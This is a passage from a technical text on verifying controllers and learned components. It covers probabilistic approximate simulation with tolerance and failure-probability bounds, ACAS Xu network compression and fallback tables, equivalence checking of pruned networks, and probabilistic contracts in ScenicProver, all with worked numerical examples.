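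Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*, therefore allow two kinds of error. The outputs of the two models may differ by up to ε, as in an ε-approximate simulation, and the relation may fail at each step with probability at most δ. Their models are Markov decision processes, in which a controller chooses an input, and the current state and that input determine the probabilities of the next state.

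### Two coins

Ordinary simulation matches one step with another. A random step has many possible outcomes, so here simulation has to match whole distributions. It does this using a coupling, a way of producing two random results together so that each keeps its own distribution.

Suppose coin A shows heads with probability 0.5 and coin B with probability 0.6. Tossed separately, the coins agree half the time. If a single random number between 0 and 1 determines both results instead, coin A shows heads when the number is below 0.5, and coin B when it is below 0.6.

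| Random number | Coin A | Coin B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | heads | heads | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | tails | heads | 0.1 |
| above 0.6 | tails | tails | 0.4 |

Each coin still lands heads as often as before, but the two now disagree only 10% of the time. No coupling can make them disagree less often, because their probabilities of heads differ by 0.1.

Haesaert and colleagues use couplings to extend a relation R between states to a relation between distributions, which they call a δ-lifting. Two distributions are in the δ-lifting of R if some coupling of them produces a pair in R with probability at least 1 − δ. For the coins, if R means "both show the same side", the smallest possible δ is 0.1.

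### A tolerance and a failure probability

Let u and i be the abstract state and input, and v and j the concrete ones. The models are in an (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic simulation if there is a relation R such that:

- the outputs of every related pair of states are at most ε apart;
- for every related pair (u, v) and every abstract input i, there is a concrete input j for which the distributions of the next states u′ and v′ are in the δ-lifting of R;
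- the distributions of the initial states are in the δ-lifting of R too.

The interface is the rule that turns i into j. It may also use the current states, so it can correct differences between the models.

In the earlier relations, the abstract model had to match whatever the concrete model did. This definition starts from abstract inputs because an engineer designs a controller for the simple abstract model and then wants to run it on the complicated concrete one. Every input the controller produces therefore needs a concrete counterpart.

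The water tank from the previous section illustrates the trade-off between ε and δ. Two copies of the sampled tank have the same setting, but one has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees added at each step. A difference of d degrees between them becomes 0.9·d + w after a step, where w is the noise. Let R contain all pairs at most ε apart. A pair exactly ε apart leaves R if the noise pushes it outward by more than 0.1·ε.

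| Tolerance ε (degrees) | Smallest δ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.023 |
| 0.3 | 0.0013 |
| 0.4 | 0.00003 |

These values of δ describe the worst pair in R, as the definition requires. For a tolerance of 0.1 degrees, δ is 16%, but over a long run the noisy tank is more than 0.1 degrees from the other only about 0.001% of the time, because the pair is rarely near the edge of R. Two tanks at equal temperatures would need noise of ten standard deviations to move more than 0.1 degrees apart in one step.

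The requirement is strict because the relation has to cover controllers that nobody has designed yet, and how often each pair of states occurs usually depends on the controller. A failure rate averaged over test runs therefore cannot be used as δ.

### The guarantee for a finite run

Consider a run with outputs at times 0, 1, …, N. Let A be a set of acceptable output sequences, such as those that stay within half a degree of the desired temperature. Let A⁻ contain the sequences that remain acceptable even if every output shifts by up to ε, and A⁺ the sequences that come within ε of an acceptable one at every time. The main theorem says that for every controller of the abstract model there is a controller of the concrete model such that

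P_abstract(A⁻) − γ ≤ P_concrete(A) ≤ P_abstract(A⁺) + γ

where 1 − γ = (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹

The concrete controller contains a copy of the abstract model. At each step it looks up the abstract controller's input, translates it through the interface and applies the result to the concrete system. It then measures the new concrete state v′ and uses the coupling to draw a matching abstract state u′. If the pair leaves R, the controller switches to a recovery strategy. The theorem holds for any recovery strategy, because the proof counts every such run as a possible failure.

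The initial states are related with probability at least 1 − δ, and each of the N steps keeps a related pair related with at least that probability. By induction, the pair stays in R for the whole run with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹. On those runs the outputs never differ by more than ε, so if the abstract outputs lie in A⁻, the concrete outputs lie in A. The remaining runs have total probability at most γ, which gives the lower bound. A similar argument gives the upper bound.

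Since the bound δ holds for every related pair, the probability that the next step succeeds is at least 1 − δ, whatever happened before. This argument therefore doesn't need the assumption that failures are independent, which the calculation for a thousand images of digits did need.

### Two rooms and an office

In the first case study, a controller heats two connected rooms, which start at 16 and 14 degrees. The concrete model's state variables are the two room temperatures and the deviation of the outdoor temperature from its mean. The abstract model keeps only the room temperatures and has no noise. The interface adjusts the heating so that both models have the same expected room temperatures after the next step, and the actual temperatures differ only by the noise.

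Haesaert and colleagues choose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073 from the trade-off curve. The goal is to bring both rooms to between 20.5 and 21 degrees and keep them there. To allow for ε, the abstract controller has to target the narrower range of 20.66 to 20.84 degrees.

In a simulation of 200 steps, the error exceeded 0.16 degrees four times, whereas δ = 0.073 allows an average of about 15. Most of this gap comes from a simplification in δ. The model's noise has a factor of 0.07 in one direction and 0.03 in the other, but using 0.07 for both reproduces the value of δ. With the correct factors, the error exceeds 0.16 degrees on about 2.5% of steps, or about five in 200.

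Haesaert and colleagues expect the rooms to meet the goal "with a high confidence", but the theorem does not support this for a run of 200 steps, where γ is greater than 0.999999. Their confidence depends on the recovery strategy, which resets the abstract temperatures to match the real ones after each failure. Banach and colleagues needed the same kind of jump to resume the matching after the queue's reset.

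The second study covers a much shorter period. An office has to stay within 0.5 degrees of its nominal temperature for 30 minutes, or six five-minute steps. The concrete model has five state variables, four for the building and one for the weather. Its noise comes from the heat of ten people, errors in the weather forecast, and sunshine through about six square metres of window.

FAUST², a tool that computes such probabilities by dividing the state space into a grid, could not give tight guarantees for five variables. The researchers therefore built four reduced models and chose one with two variables. They limited its heating corrections to a fifth of the heater's full power, because larger inputs increase the error between the models. The reported results correspond to ε ≈ 0.20 and δ ≈ 0.01, so the reduced model must stay within about 0.30 degrees instead of 0.5.

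Even with two variables, the grid had 26 million points, and the computation took just under 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Source of possible failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| The reduced model leaves the narrower band | 0.1588 |
| Error of the grid | 0.0983 |
| The relation breaks within six steps | 0.0585 |
| Total | 0.3156 |

The office therefore stays within its 0.5-degree band with probability at least 0.6844. (The last contribution is 1 − 0.99⁶. The exponent is six instead of seven because both models start at the origin, where they are certainly related.)

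In 100,000 simulated runs, the office stayed within the band 99.9% of the time. From a less favourable starting point, at the edge of the narrower band, the guaranteed probability was 0.6704 and the observed rate was 99.87%. The bound is correct but allows about 300 times as many failures as occurred. Half of that allowance is due to ε, which narrows the band for the reduced model. The reduced model left this narrower band in 14% of runs, but the office only had to stay within the wider one.

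### A thousand steps

As with the digit reader, a failure probability that looks small for one step may give no useful guarantee over a long run. The probability that the relation breaks at least once in n steps can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is 63% for δ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

| δ per step | 6 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
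| 0.00001 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% |

The office controller takes 288 steps a day. At δ = 0.01, the theorem allows a 94% chance that the relation breaks on the first day. To keep the chance of a break below 1% over a year, δ would have to be about one in ten million.

Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, reduce the loss for goals that a run can complete, such as reaching a target temperature. They work backwards through the abstract model and subtract δ only for steps that a run takes before it reaches the target. Suppose the abstract model reaches the target with probability ½ at every step. The guaranteed probability V of getting there eventually then satisfies

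V = ½ + ½·V − δ

so V = 1 − 2δ. For δ = 0.01 this is 0.98, and the initial draw lowers it to 0.97, with no limit on the length of the run. An average run needs two steps, and each costs δ. A requirement to stay within a band never finishes, so its cost keeps growing.

Both errors add up over successive development steps. If one model approximates a second with (ε₁, δ₁) and the second approximates a third with (ε₂, δ₂), then the first approximates the third with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Haesaert and colleagues use this to remove Gaussian noise in two stages, first capping it and then deleting what is left. For the tank, capping the noise at three standard deviations adds 0.0027 to δ, and deleting the capped noise adds 0.3 degrees to ε. The combined δ is twice the tank's value in the table because the cap applies to large noise in both directions.

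For systems that run side by side, *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) takes the largest tolerance and combines the failure probabilities δᵢ as 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)⋯(1 − δₙ). Ten systems, each with δ = 0.01, have a combined failure probability of about 0.096 per step.

### A concession with a probability

One can read this relation as a retrenchment whose concession carries a probability, although Haesaert and colleagues do not mention retrenchment.

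| Part of the retrenchment | Counterpart in the probabilistic simulation |
|---|---|
| Retrieve relation G | the pair (u, v) is in R |
| Within relation P | j is the interface's translation of i |
| Output relation O | the outputs are at most ε apart |
| Concedes relation C | the pair (u′, v′) is outside R |

The coupling supplies the abstract step that the retrenchment obligation requires, because the controller draws u′ after measuring v′. The probabilistic relation adds a limit of δ on how often C may occur, whereas the concession for the Mondex hash function had no numerical limit.

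The limit also makes a trivial relation easier to spot than a default retrenchment. With δ = 1, any two systems are related, but γ is then also 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

On the other hand, this concession is very weak, because it admits every pair outside R, whether the temperature error is 0.17 degrees or 17. A carefully written retrenchment would describe what happens after a failure, and that description could be combined with probability bounds. In the two-room study, the same calculation that gives δ = 0.073 for errors above 0.16 degrees gives about 0.0001 for errors above 0.3. A concession could therefore allow errors between 0.16 and 0.3 degrees on up to 7.3% of steps and larger errors on no more than 0.01%, which would be more informative to a building manager than δ alone.

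### Estimating the relation from data

Both case studies compare a model with a simpler model. The equations for the office were fitted to measurements, and neither ε nor δ includes the fitting error. Researchers have since tried to establish such relations from observations of the system itself. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), most of these methods divide the state space into cells and typically need measurements of the full state.

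Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, start from a list of observed steps, each with a state, an input and the next state. They don't know the system's equations or the distribution of its noise. For each cell and input, they estimate a range for the probability of moving to each other cell. The abstract model contains these ranges instead of exact probabilities, and any guarantee must hold for the worst values within them.

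The relation has to hold at every state in a cell, but a finite set of observations gives no direct information about the states between them. Nazeri and colleagues cover those states using known Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much the next state can change when the current state or input changes slightly. They also assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that independent noise acts on each state variable.

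The last assumption saves a lot of data. For a robot with four state variables and 20 intervals for each, estimating each variable separately requires 80 probability ranges for every cell and input, while a model that treats the state as a whole needs up to 160,000. On benchmarks that include a pendulum, a unicycle and a four-dimensional robot, this approach raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points over an earlier method and used up to 23 times less memory.

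The two-room model violates the assumption because its noise tends to warm one room while cooling the other. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a change of variables can sometimes help. In this model, the sum and difference of the two temperatures have independent noise.

Their method also keeps δ from accumulating. If the estimated ranges contain the true probabilities, the relation never breaks, so δ is zero. Misleading data could still make some range wrong. The user sets a limit β on the probability of this, and β applies once to the whole data set, however long the system runs. Nazeri and colleagues put the uncertainty into the abstract model partly because accumulating errors gives conservative results over long runs. However, this makes the abstract model more pessimistic, since the worst values may apply at every step.

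Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate the gap between a simple robot model and a detailed simulator with random behaviour. An earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic. In their tests of its controller, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Their method samples states, repeats each step many times and bounds the average gap as a function of state and input. It assumes Lipschitz bounds and a known limit on the variance of the simulator's results.

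A bound on the average gap is weaker than a δ, because a robot that is on course on average may still hit an obstacle. The one-step condition for the stochastic simulation functions in the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also applies to an average, but a further theorem derives from it a probability that the two trajectories stay close.

The confidence stated by Sangeerth and colleagues also looks too high. Their proof bounds the sampling error at each state and input separately, but the result requires the estimates at all sampled points to be accurate at once. With a variance of at most 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 repetitions, the chance of a bad estimate at one point is at most 0.0001. For 1,000 points, the standard method of adding these bounds gives a chance of at most 0.1 that at least one estimate is bad.

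Other methods offer guarantees of different strengths. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that the estimated transition probabilities approach those of the abstract model as the data set grows. This limit has the same drawback as the o(1) term in the sampled heater, since an engineer has only finite data. In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) use sample runs to estimate the distance between two random systems, whereas earlier algorithms needed the exact transition probabilities. They also prove how many samples their algorithm needs for a given accuracy.

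*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a neural network to compress the state before building the abstract model. Its definition requires that, at each moment when the abstract run is in the goal region, the real system is in its own goal region with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this condition applies to each moment separately, it does not by itself limit the chance of a failure at some moment during a long run.

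Data can support these relations only while the system keeps behaving as it did during the measurements. If ten more people move into the office, the heat they give off changes the distribution of the noise, and the engineers have to collect new data.

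## Neural networks compared with a reference

Some learned components imitate a reference that can be evaluated exactly, such as a table of decisions or an older network. Engineers can check such a component against its reference without measuring the component's surroundings. The reference serves as the abstract model, and the comparison can cover every input in a stated region instead of a sample.

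### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, began as a table. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed the best responses in advance. Once a second, the aircraft uses seven quantities to look up scores in the table: the distance and direction of the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table gives a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft acts on the advisory with the best score.

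The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version reduced by a factor of 180, which still had 120 million states and took more than 2 GB. They judged that older certified avionics needed a representation smaller than 120 MB. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. It took 2.4 MB, and its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Because this network was 50 times slower than the table, they later divided the work among 45 small networks, which together need about as much memory as the single network.

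Accurate scores did not guarantee the right advisory, because the two best scores in a state are often close and a small error can reverse their order. With an ordinary training objective, which penalises errors in the scores, the network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the share rose to 90–94%.

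Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found much larger disagreements when they compared five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it orders a turn. Some of the disagreement may reflect different versions of the tables, since the five in this comparison hold about 450 million states, nearly four times as many as the one that Julian and colleagues describe.

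An average over all states hides poor agreement in the states that need a manoeuvre, because most states need none. If 95% of states were clear of conflict, and the network agreed with the reference in 98% of those states and 60% of the rest, the average agreement would still be 96%.

### A network with a fallback table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where they have verified that it agrees acceptably with the table. They divide the space of encounters into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give anywhere inside is one that the table gives at some corner. It must therefore give the same advisory as the corners if they all agree, but may give any of their advisories if they differ.

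Verification tools check this by calculating which outputs are possible across a whole box, because a box contains infinitely many encounters and they cannot all be tested individually. A fast tool called DeepPoly settles the easier boxes by overestimating the set of possible outputs, and slower solvers check the boxes it leaves undecided. For aircraft at two fixed speeds with no vertical separation, there were 304,000 boxes to check. The boxes that fail go into a fallback table. In flight, a check module uses this table if the current encounter lies in a failed box, and the network otherwise.

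This division acts as a within relation. Let B be the set of encounters in verified boxes, N(x) the network's advisory for an encounter x, and T(x) the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners of the box around x. Verification proves that

x ∈ B ⇒ N(x) ∈ T(x)

The condition x ∈ B takes the place of P, and there is no concession. A program using the bounded queue had to keep itself within P, but here the check module tests the condition in flight. The aircraft uses the table outside B, so its advisory belongs to T(x) for every encounter covered. The hybrid is therefore a strict refinement of a specification that allows any of the corners' advisories, although the network alone is not.

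A poor network does not make the hybrid unsafe, because the aircraft would carry the whole table if the network failed in every box. The within relation would then never be true. In an ordinary retrenchment this has no penalty for the developer, but here it uses up the memory that the network was supposed to save. The size of the fallback table therefore shows how much the network contributes.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran the neural networks from two simplified open-source systems at every grid point and stored every point where a network's advisory was wrong. One system turns the aircraft, and the other makes it climb or descend.

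| System | Networks | Fallback table | Total | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| Vertical | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

The researchers trained and tested the network on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but is harmless here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for numerical limits on a network's errors on unseen inputs, and Christensen and colleagues argue that checking the whole grid satisfies this with a limit of zero.

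However, the figures do not show that the hybrid saves memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB required by the much larger ACAS Xu table. Their simplified horizontal system has 40 × 53,792 grid points, or about 2.2 million. An ordinary array storing each point's advisory in one byte would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid. For the vertical system, the array would take 35 MiB, while the hybrid takes 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a leaner encoding would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories in each byte would shrink the array to about 17 MiB. The hybrid might do better at full scale, though they warn against reading their figures as estimates for a certified system.

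The guarantee also covers less than the earlier one, because it applies only to grid points, not to whole boxes. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before using the network or the fallback table. The system therefore reproduces a table that is also read at the nearest grid point, as Julian and colleagues describe theirs. It might not reproduce a table that interpolates between grid points, which is how Christensen and colleagues describe the original implementations.

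Boniol and colleagues compressed the full-size tables into binary decision diagrams, which give exactly the table's advisory at every grid point. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes/no questions, here about the binary digits that encode an encounter, and it saves space by storing identical branches only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Strict refinement was therefore possible for a single intruder, in about 12 MB total.

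The diagrams leave out the scores. ACAS Xu needs them when it faces several intruders, because it combines the scores for each intruder into one decision. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. A network that reproduces scores could still be useful for encounters with several intruders, but the networks in the hybrids of Christensen and colleagues are trained only to pick the best advisory.

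### When the reference is wrong

A hybrid that matches the table also reproduces its mistakes. Boniol and colleagues checked the five tables against ten safety properties that other researchers had devised for the networks, and found that four fail on at least one table. For each failure, the method produced a specific encounter in which the original table also gave the advisory that violated the property. Either these properties require something that the aircraft should not always do, or the table is wrong, and comparing a network with the table cannot show which.

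Properties of single advisories also don't determine whether the aircraft collide, because each advisory changes the flight path, which changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, to look for a starting point outside the system's range.

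Bak and Tran found near-collisions in less than a minute by working backwards. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. Random simulation is much less effective at finding such cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million runs contained 17 near-collisions on average, and none involved speeds as extreme as those Bak and Tran found.

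Bak and Tran also proved a modified system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This system rounds its inputs to a grid before running the network, so it behaves like a large table. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Because they did not analyse the original table, their results do not show whether it would have caused the same collisions.

Some disagreements with the table may be improvements. In the first simulations by Julian and colleagues, the large network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.55. In one encounter from their later tests, the small networks issued an alert seven seconds before the table would have and avoided a near-collision. The researchers attribute such gains to the network's smooth transitions between grid points. In ten million encounters with the final networks and an updated table, the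 rates were 1.45 for the networks and 1.47 for the table, a difference that chance could explain. A hybrid overrules the network whenever it disagrees with the table, even where the network's advisory is better.

### Two kinds of equivalence

The reference can also be another network. Engineers often prune a validated network by removing connections that seem to matter little, then retrain it to recover some of the lost accuracy. Julian and colleagues tried this on their large network. By the time they had removed 60% of the connections, the share of wrong advisories had doubled.

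Let f₁ be the reference network, f₂ its replacement and X a set of inputs. The networks are ε-equivalent on X if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

where ‖·‖ is a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest difference in any output. They are top-1 equivalent if, for every x in X, the same output is largest in both. Top-1 equivalence suits a classifier, whose outputs are scores for the possible classes and whose answer is the class with the highest score.

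A network's scores can be close to the reference's without giving the same answer, and the reverse is also possible. For example, scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 but give different answers, while (10, 0) and (5, 0) differ by 5 and give the same answer. The first pair illustrates why Julian and colleagues had to change their training objective.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) showed that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) showed the same for top-1 equivalence. Running both networks on a single input can confirm that they disagree there, but no known algorithm can quickly prove equivalence for every equivalent pair.

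### Following the difference through the layers

Bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting the ranges can greatly overestimate the difference between the networks. Suppose the reference network multiplies its input x by 2.1, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by 3.1. Most networks in this field use the middle operation, called ReLU. An engineer replaces the reference with a network whose weights are rounded to 2 and 3. For x between −1 and 1, the reference's output lies between 0 and 6.51 and the replacement's between 0 and 6. Subtracting these ranges gives a possible difference of anything from −6 to 6.51. This range is far too wide because each extreme compares one network's output at x = 1 with the other's at x = −1.

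Differential verification runs both networks in parallel and bounds their difference after each layer. Let h₁ and h₂ be their values after the ReLU.

| Stage | Difference | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| input | x − x | 0 |
| first weight | 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| ReLU | h₁ − h₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| second weight | 3.1·h₁ − 3·h₂ | −0.31 to 0.51 |

The bounds survive the ReLU because replacing negative numbers by zero never moves two numbers further apart. For the last row, rewrite the difference as

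3.1·(h₁ − h₂) + 0.1·h₂

The first term lies between −0.31 and 0.31. The second lies between 0 and 0.2, because h₂ is at most 2. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.51. The difference is 0.51 at x = 1, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is loose, but splitting the input range at zero tightens it. For negative x both networks output 0, and for positive x the same calculation gives a difference between 0 and 0.51.

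Each layer multiplies the incoming difference by its weights and adds a new difference caused by the change in weights. The sampled heater followed the same pattern, e′ ≤ a·e + c, with time steps in place of layers. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up differences from many others, so the factor a can easily exceed 1 and the bounds can grow quickly with depth.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improves on ReluDiff, an earlier tool of this kind. When a ReLU's input may be either positive or negative, ReluDiff replaces the formula for the difference between the two networks with fixed lower and upper bounds, which loses information about how the difference depends on the input. NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds that keep some of this information. It also gives selected neurons their own variables, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. The paper illustrates the improvement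 by comparing a small network, with two inputs between −2 and 2, to a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff with sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff with added variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate on 49 networks for tasks such as collision avoidance and image classification. NeuroDiff requires both networks to have the same layout. A pruned network still has the same layout as the original if its missing connections are treated as weights of zero.

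Networks with different layouts were much harder to compare. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2021 that an earlier optimisation-based method had worked for several small cases, such as two networks that read 64-pixel images of digits and had 84 ReLUs in total. Their own method beat it on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks, but they recommended ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for networks that differ only in rounding.

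### Agreement where the reference is confident

Earlier proofs of top-1 equivalence covered only small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. The property is usually false over a larger region because pruning almost always changes some answers. Teuber and colleagues (2024) also found that differential verification, which greatly speeds up proofs of ε-equivalence, does not help with top-1 equivalence.

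Two ε-equivalent networks can choose different classes when the winning class has only a small lead. Suppose ε = 1, so that each score differs by less than 1 between the networks. The winner's score may fall by almost 1 while a rival's rises by almost 1, so the lead may shrink by almost 2. If the lead in the reference network is only 0.1, this bound does not rule out a different answer. If the lead is at least 2, the same class must win in both networks.

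Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the reference is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores z₁, z₂, … into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class i the share

e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

If this share is at least δ, which here is a confidence threshold and not a failure probability, then class i leads every other class j by at least

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

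This holds because the share of class i cannot exceed e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ), so this fraction must be at least δ whenever the share is, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula. A confidence of 90% guarantees a lead of about 2.2, and 99% a lead of about 4.6. In the example with ε = 1, the networks must agree wherever the reference is at least 88.1% confident. The replacement is δ-top-1 equivalent to the reference if both give the same answer on every input where the reference's confidence is at least δ.

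This makes useful claims possible over much larger regions. The researchers' tool, VeryDiff, proved 327% more of the benchmark cases for this property than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300×. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup was more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5× in the ninth. It may still fail to prove some true properties because it refines its bounds only by splitting the input region.

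The confidence threshold is another within relation, but a user cannot easily test it. The ACAS Xu hybrid checks its condition in flight, whereas this condition depends on the confidence of the reference network, which the engineers pruned to avoid having to run it. Someone who sees only the replacement's output therefore does not know whether the guarantee applies. Exchanging the two networks in the proof would make the condition testable, but it would then depend on the confidence of the replacement, which nobody has validated.

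The property also relies on the reference being right when it is confident. Teuber and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that engineers already trust the reference, and they suggest separate work on training networks to estimate their confidence correctly. If the bank's digit reader were 99% confident when it misread a barred seven, a pruned version that made the same mistake would satisfy the property.

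### Retrenchment and learned components

Nobody appears to have published an application of retrenchment to a learned component. Bernhard Beckert came close: he used retrenchment for Java's integers with Schlager and later helped develop confidence-based equivalence. The later work presents its condition on confidence as a new equivalence property for networks.

Strict refinement has been applied to neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (2024) describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control envelope, which is a model of the control actions that keep a system safe. A verification tool then checks that the network always chooses an action within the envelope. If it does, the network refines the envelope and keeps the system safe for an unlimited time, even though the tool checks the network separately from the system it controls. The network doesn't have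 to match a reference exactly, because the envelope allows a choice of actions, but someone has to write the envelope and prove it safe.

Both comparisons in this section can nevertheless take the form of a retrenchment.

| Part | ACAS Xu hybrid | Pruned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Within relation P | the encounter lies in a verified box | the reference's confidence is at least δ |
| Output relation O | the advisory is one of the table's at the corners | both networks choose the same class |
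| Concedes relation C | false | false |
| Outside P | the aircraft uses the table | no guarantee |

The classifier's concession is empty, but developers could extend P to less confident inputs and concede a limited disagreement there. For example, they could require the replacement to pick one of the reference's two highest-scoring classes. They would have to prove that this limit holds for the whole region, as they do for agreement. Users of a medical classifier might find this guarantee valuable if the reference's second choice is a reasonable diagnosis.

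## Systems with learned perception

A camera system for detecting obstacles has no table or older network as a reference, because the right answer depends on what is on the road. Engineers can still write down what the rest of the vehicle needs from the camera system, usually as a contract, and test how often it meets that need.

### Contracts and their rules

In a contract, let A be the assumption about a component's surroundings and Γ the component's guarantee. (Most papers write G for the guarantee, but here G is the retrieve relation.) Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, apply contracts to whole runs of a system. A run satisfies the contract if

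A ⇒ Γ

is true of it. A run on which A fails satisfies the contract trivially, just as a retrenchment has nothing to prove outside its within relation.

Contracts have their own form of refinement. One contract, (A₁, Γ₁), refines another, (A₂, Γ₂), if for every run

(A₂ ⇒ A₁) ∧ ((A₁ ⇒ Γ₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ Γ₂))

For one contract to refine another, the first must apply wherever the second does, and any run that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second. For example, "accurate to 0.1 metres in any weather" refines "accurate to 0.2 metres in dry weather".

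A run satisfies the composition of two contracts exactly when it satisfies both. Suppose a distance sensor guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres, and a brake controller guarantees safety assuming the error is at most 0.1 metres. The composed contract can guarantee safety without assuming anything about the error, because the sensor's guarantee already bounds it.

The digit reader's guarantee held only with some probability, so it could not satisfy a strict assumption. The ScenicProver tool avoids this problem by keeping probabilities out of the contracts. Each contract is a strict statement about a run, and the probability applies to the claim that a randomly drawn run satisfies it.

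### How ScenicProver combines evidence

Users describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. They specify, for example, how often it rains and how wide the car in front may be. The environment and the system together determine a distribution of runs. For each contract, ScenicProver needs a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c, which is how often the method behind p gives a correct bound. The evidence can come from three sources:

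- Tests: the tool simulates n independent runs, counts the successes and calculates p with a standard exact method for such counts.
- Proofs: the user proves the contract in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A valid proof covers every run, so p is 1.
- Assumptions: the user supplies p and c, for instance from a manufacturer's specifications.

Rules then use these numbers to derive a contract for the whole system. In the table, w is the probability that the first contract's assumption holds.

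| Operation | Resulting contract | Lower bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | a contract that the first one refines | p₁ | c₁ |
| Composition | both contracts hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁·c₂ |
| Weak merge | at least one assumption holds, and at least one guarantee follows | w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ | c₁·c₂ |

The composition rule adds failure rates. If perception fails on at most 5% of runs and the brakes on at most 1%, then at most 6% of runs contain either failure, however the failures are related. The confidences multiply because Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. One set of simulations can be used for several contracts, which would break this assumption, but the effect is tiny. Two bounds that each hold with 99.9% confidence hold together with at least 99.8% confidence, whether or not they are independent.

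Vin and colleagues introduced the weak merge to reduce the amount of testing. Its second bound requires evidence only from runs outside the first contract's assumption. Suppose a user has proved that a sensor works in sunshine and wants to test it in rain. The tool draws random scenes, counts the sunny ones as successes without simulating them, and simulates the rest, so the user does not need to know w.

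### A braking system and a drone

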